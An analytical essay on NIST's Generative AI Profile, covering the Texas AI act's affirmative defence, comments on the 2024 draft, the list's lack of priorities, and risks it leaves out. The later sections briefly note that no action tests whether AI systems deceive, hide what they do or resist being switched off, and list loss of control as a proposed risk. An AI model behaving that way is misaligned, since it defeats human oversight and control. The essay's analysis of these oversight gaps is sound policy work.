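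Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes an affirmative defence, which is one that the defendant has to raise and prove. According to Skadden, it covers companies that discover violations through "substantially complying" with the latest version of the Profile. The statute is narrower than that. Under section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

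- feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, provided that the defendant substantially complies with the Profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI

Complying with the Profile therefore gives a company a defence only if the company also found the violation through internal review. If a red team found it, the company has a defence even if it doesn't comply with the Profile.

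The defence is one of several protections. Before suing, the attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and makes any policy changes needed to prevent another. Private individuals cannot sue under the act. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

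The act's main prohibitions on companies concern intent, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. Most of the Profile's actions address accidental failures. If the retailer's assistant invented a refund policy, that would not violate these prohibitions, though it might break other laws. The defence seems most useful to a large company whose reviewers discover that one of its teams has built something illegal, such as an advertising tool designed to exclude people of a certain religion from housing offers.

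Such a company would have to show that it "substantially complies" with 212 suggested actions, all of which are optional. The chapter does not define the phrase, which can be read in at least three ways, so the attorney general and the courts would have to decide what it means.

The simplest but worst reading would be for a court to count the actions and require most of them. The court would then give large and small actions equal weight, and would penalise deployers for not doing work that only a developer can do.

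A court could instead require a company to take every action that applies to it. That would at least be fair to deployers, but it would turn NIST's suggestions into requirements and lead to arguments over which actions apply.

The third possibility is for a court to ask whether the company used the Profile as NIST intended, by setting a risk tolerance, choosing actions to match its risks, and carrying them out. This fits the document best, but a company with a very generous tolerance could choose three easy actions and say that it had complied. The court would need to examine whether the choices were reasonable, and the Profile has no standard for that.

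On any of these readings, a company is better off with a written record of which actions it chose, which it left out and why. The record would also help if the attorney general investigated a complaint, since the attorney general can then ask for the metrics the company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and a description of its monitoring and safeguards. The retailer could take much of this information from the evidence column of its shortlist.

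The record should also include the version of the Profile that the company used, because the defence depends on the "most recent version". If NIST revises the Profile, a company that had matched its work to the July 2024 text might have to redo some of it, and the Texas clause contains no transition period. The company could fall back on another recognised framework, presumably including the AI RMF itself, but NIST is revising that too.

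## Whether the list is too broad and too little ranked

Much of the criticism of the Profile dates from the draft that NIST released for comment on 29 April 2024, which had about twice as many actions as the final text. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order* gives the draft's totals as 13 risks and more than 400 actions. The figure of 13 seems to be a mistake, because CIPL's *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2024), a submission from a policy group at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reprints the draft's list of 12 risks.

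### A minimum set of more than 300 actions

In the draft, NIST told organisations to prioritise actions according to their own situations. It also labelled some subcategories "foundational" and wrote that these "should be considered as the minimum set of actions to be taken". The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) counted over 315 actions with this label and pointed out that the two instructions conflict. An organisation that must take that many actions as a minimum has little room to set its own priorities.

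The number was so high because NIST applied the label to whole subcategories, and to most of them, as Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) explained in GovAI's submission, *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*. One important action in a subcategory was enough to bring every other action in that subcategory into the minimum set. For example, the set included the draft's MP-4.1-012, a long list of ways to make results reproducible, including sharing data publicly or privately. SIIA objected that this could expose valuable intellectual property and create a security risk.

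SIIA asked NIST to match actions to the risk of each system, divide work clearly between developers and deployers, consider small and medium-sized firms, and help with setting priorities. In the final text, NIST cut the list to 212 actions and dropped the label. NIST lists 82 submissions on the draft, so it isn't clear that SIIA prompted either change.

Both changes made the Profile less demanding, but they did little to meet the four requests. NIST still assigns actor tasks to whole subcategories, and none of the final actions is specifically for small firms. NIST also dropped the label, which was the draft's only attempt to separate essential actions from the rest.

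NIST cut some tables more than others. SIIA's appendix names more than 50 draft actions that it wanted NIST to refine, and their IDs roughly indicate how long the draft's tables were. MEASURE 2.10, on privacy risk, had at least 14 actions in the draft and has 3 in the final text. GOVERN 6.1, on third parties, went from at least 15 to 10. NIST moved some actions instead of cutting them. For example, the action on minimum thresholds for release was GV-4.3-003 in the draft and is now GV-1.3-002.

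### What other commenters wanted

CIPL warned that the actions might be unworkable, especially for organisations with few resources, and asked NIST to consolidate them. It said the list was long partly because the actions were arranged by function, which scattered similar actions on content provenance across the tables. BSA (2024), another software trade association, asked NIST to match its recommendations to each organisation's role and to tailor its advice on red-teaming to specific circumstances. These requests come from industry groups whose members would have to do the work, so they had an interest in reducing it.

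GovAI has no such interest, and it also found the list hard to use. Murray and colleagues suggested marking each action as "core" or "non-core", then sorting the actions by the maturity of the organisation, since some developers had no internal audit function, and by the maturity of the technology. One draft action suggested a feedback form or a hotline for users, which any company can set up straight away, but another relied on watermarks, blockchain and other ways of tracking content that might need further development.

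SIIA had a similar worry about provenance technology. So did the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), which cautioned that labels and watermarks are undermined by their limits unless organisations also take other measures. NIST kept dozens of provenance actions in the final text but worded some of them cautiously. An organisation following MG-2.2-007, for example, would use real-time auditing tools only "where they can be demonstrated to aid" in tracing content.

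GovAI and EPIC also wanted NIST to add risks. This is compatible with wanting a more usable list, because length and lack of order are separate problems. A reader can manage a list of 400 actions if 20 are marked as the place to start, but would still not know where to begin with 212 unmarked ones.

### The argument for an order

The objection to the final text can be put as three premises:

1. No ordinary organisation can carry out 212 actions.
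2. A useful guide to a task that nobody can finish shows what to do first.
3. The Profile doesn't show this.

It follows that the Profile is less useful than it should be.

The claim about capacity is easy to accept. If a small firm has one employee who can spend a day a week on this work, and the average action takes three days, the whole list would take about 12 years.

NIST doesn't ask any organisation to take every action. It wrote in the AI RMF that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and that some organisations may select from the categories and subcategories while others have the capacity to apply them all. This is a good answer to the charge that NIST demands too much, and a better one now that there is no minimum set. But the lack of an order matters more if almost every organisation has to choose which actions to take.

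A defender of the Profile could say that the right order depends on context. A newspaper that uses a model to draft picture captions might worry most about false content and copyright, while a clinic that uses one to summarise patient records might worry most about privacy and medical errors. No single ranking would suit both, and the draft's foundational label shows what can happen when NIST tries to set one minimum for everyone.

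However, some actions have to come early because others depend on them, and this varies much less with context than importance does. GV-1.6-001, for instance, is to list the organisation's generative AI systems in its inventory. The newspaper and the clinic both need to do this before they can assess, monitor or switch off those systems. Even a shop with one chatbot needs to do it first, though its inventory may be a single line.

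The tables contain several other dependencies of this kind:

| Do first | Do afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.6-001: list the generative AI systems in use | GV-6.2-004: set up monitoring of suppliers' systems | Nobody can monitor a system they don't know about |
| MG-2.4-004: set criteria for switching a system off | MG-2.4-002: escalate incidents that meet the criteria | Staff need the criteria to know when to escalate |
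| MS-2.7-005: measure how reliable provenance methods are | MS-2.8-003: use such methods to record the history of content | An unreliable method could produce a false record |
| MAP 5.1: identify the likely impacts | GV-6.2-003: plan the response to a supplier's failure | NIST wants the plan to match those impacts |

Neither the numbering nor the order of the tables shows these dependencies. MG-2.4-002 relies on MG-2.4-004, and GV-6.2-003, under GOVERN, relies on work under MAP. NIST acknowledges in the AI RMF that some subcategories have elements that "logically should take place before certain subcategory decisions". It could have marked a dozen or so prerequisites in the Profile without claiming to know any organisation's priorities. The argument that priorities depend on context therefore rules out a universal ranking by importance, but it doesn't rule out a short list of things to do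 first.

### Ranking risks and ranking actions

NIST gives some attention to priorities. It suggests that organisations "enumerate and rank risks based on their likelihood and potential impact" (MP-5.1-002) and keep an up-to-date hierarchy of the risks they have identified or expect (GV-1.3-005).

Both actions are narrower than they first appear. MP-5.1-002 begins with harms related to content provenance, such as deepfakes and tampered content, and ends with how well provenance techniques address them. GV-1.3-005 is more general, but the only issues it names are model collapse and algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model and so may fail in the same way at the same time. Its only tag is Harmful Bias and Homogenization, so a reader filtering the tables for privacy or security would miss it.

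More importantly, both are about ranking risks, and a ranking of risks doesn't determine which actions to take first. Suppose the clinic expects to lose $100,000 a year to leaks of patient records and $40,000 to errors in summaries. The best extra safeguard against leaks costs $20,000 a year and would prevent a tenth of the losses from leaks, saving $10,000. A better procedure for checking summaries costs $5,000 and would prevent half of the losses from errors, saving $20,000. The clinic should start with the summaries, even though leaks are the larger risk.

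Real estimates would be far rougher than this, and a clinic shouldn't treat harm to patients as only a financial loss. But the example shows that the clinic would need to know how much each action costs and how much good it does. The Profile gives neither. NIST probably couldn't have given exact figures, since both vary with the system, but it could have marked actions as cheap or expensive, or noted which ones had good evidence behind them.

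### The decisions with no suggested actions

The AI RMF has an outcome for this step, MANAGE 1.2, but the Profile has no actions under it. In that outcome, "treatment of documented AI risks is prioritized" according to "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". This covers the clinic's problem quite well, because the criteria include the clinic's resources and what works, as well as the size of each risk.

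The Generative AI Profile has no suggested actions under MAP 1.5, which covers risk tolerance. Without a defined tolerance, an organisation can rank its risks but can't tell how far down the ranking it needs to act.

Several of the other omissions also concern decisions. MANAGE 1.1 covers whether development or deployment should proceed, and MANAGE 2.1 covers the resources needed and whether an alternative without AI would do. The Profile also omits MAP 3.1 and MAP 3.2, on a system's benefits and costs. It covers parts of these subjects elsewhere, such as release thresholds in GV-1.3-002, but it has far more advice on testing and documenting a system than on deciding whether the system is worth having.

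The omissions also leave some of the remaining tables without the earlier steps they depend on. MANAGE 1.3 covers responses to risks "deemed high priority", but the Profile skips the subcategory just before it, on setting priorities for treatment. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation should choose its metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks". The first action listed there is to trace the origin of digital content, and none of the nine actions explains how to decide which risks are the most significant.

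NIST attributes the missing subcategories to its working group's focus on four subjects. That explains a gap such as MAP 3.1, but it is less convincing for MAP 1.5, because governance was one of the four subjects and setting a risk tolerance is a basic part of governance. For both MAP 1.5 and MANAGE 1.2, an organisation has to turn to the more general advice in the AI RMF Playbook.

### Guides with priorities or stages

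NIST has ranked its recommendations in another profile. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* says that the draft Cyber AI Profile, since renamed the Cyber SI Profile, gives subcategories a recommended priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational"). Anyone who remembers the 2024 draft could easily misread this scale, because that draft used "foundational" to mean the minimum that every organisation should do.

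The Cyber AI Profile weakens the claim that context makes ranking impossible, since it ranks subcategories for users who also differ in size and sector. It doesn't refute the claim, because cybersecurity is an easier field to rank. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST calls information security "a mature field with widely accepted and standardized practices" but describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature. The Cyber AI Profile also doesn't rank individual actions. NIST likewise applied the foundational label to subcategories in 2024, although the Cyber AI Profile's three levels allow finer distinctions than that single label.

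The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has a separate Quick Guide to introduce newcomers to the full document. A similar guide to NIST's Profile could contain the prerequisites and a page on choosing the rest. It would be easy to add because NIST wouldn't have to renumber or rewrite any of the 212 actions.

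Other guides, such as Hall and Atherton's materials and California's form, match the work to the system's risk. This avoids a single ranking of actions for every system, but it depends heavily on putting each system in the right risk tier. The retailer's customer-record leak showed that a system can be put in the wrong one.

The submissions to NIST are good evidence that some readers wanted clearer priorities, but they don't show that organisations with a ranked list manage risks better. The Berkeley researchers also published a retrospective test use of their draft guidance. Such a test can show whether people can apply the guidance, but not whether a ranked version would work better than an unranked one.

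Someone could test whether ranking helps by giving similar organisations the same actions, ranked for some and unranked for others, and checking six months later what each had done and which serious risks it had missed. The ranked list might do worse in some cases, because a company might complete the top tier and stop even if its own greatest risk was lower down. That would be a reason to rank prerequisites first, since they are less likely to mislead anyone.

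### Gaps in a long list

Some commenters had the opposite complaint, that a list of more than 400 actions still left things out. Murray and colleagues asked NIST to consider six more risks. None of them became a separate risk in the final text, but it touches on most of them:

| Risk that GovAI proposed | Closest material in the final text |
|---|---|
| Labour automation | A brief mention of effects on labour markets, with no action |
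| Persuasion and deception | A remark that research on how language models deceive people is still emerging |
| Accidents | Actions on responding to incidents |
| Collective failure | Algorithmic monoculture, in GV-1.3-005 |
| Loss of control | Plans to halt or deactivate a system, in GV-1.3-007 and GV-1.7-001 |
| Election interference | Effects on democratic processes, in GV-1.3-006 |

EPIC proposed adding data degradation as a risk, because synthetic content can spoil the data used to train later models. NIST covers much of this under model collapse, including a check on synthetic training data in MS-2.11-005.

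NIST also widened the CBRN risk, which covered only information in the draft, to include design capabilities, but it narrowed Human-AI Configuration. In the draft, as CIPL reprinted it, this risk included misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The final definition concerns how people respond to a system, for example by relying on it too much or growing attached to it. As a result, no suggested action is about testing whether a system hides what it is doing or resists being switched off.

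NIST's rule of including only risks with some empirical evidence is defensible, since the list could otherwise have grown indefinitely. But the text has not been updated since July 2024, even though the evidence keeps changing. The clearest example is autonomous agents, which the actions barely mention. If NIST applied the same rule today, it would probably have to include more on them.

At the time, the online discussion *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents* included a proposal to add actions under GOVERN 3.2 for continuous, real-time monitoring of autonomous systems and for built-in ways for human operators to intervene. Neither is among the five actions in the final GOVERN 3.2 table. Both would matter much more for a chatbot that can send payments or change records than for one that only answers questions.

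One suggested action, MS-3.2-001, helps compensate for the Profile's age. It is to set up a process for identifying emerging risks, including by consulting people outside the organisation. It is the only action under MEASURE 3.2 and is easy to overlook, but it should be near the top of the list for anyone using the 2024 document in December 2026.

NIST's low estimate in 2024 of how much language models help people plan biological attacks shows why. In the same online discussion, a commenter objected that the RAND study NIST relied on covered only models that users reach through the developer's own service (an API). Its results might not hold for a model that anyone can download and modify, because the developer cannot monitor its use or keep its safeguards in place.

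Models have improved greatly since then, so the 2024 finding is no longer a sound basis for treating the risk as low. NIST called for ongoing assessments, and its November 2026 draft on evaluating uplift suggests that it still considers the measurement methods unsettled.

Although its judgement of the risk is outdated, the Profile does include 31 actions with the CBRN tag. But NIST doesn't rank the actions, so readers have to judge how serious each risk is from its description. A developer who took the 2024 description at face value could put those 31 actions near the bottom of their priorities.
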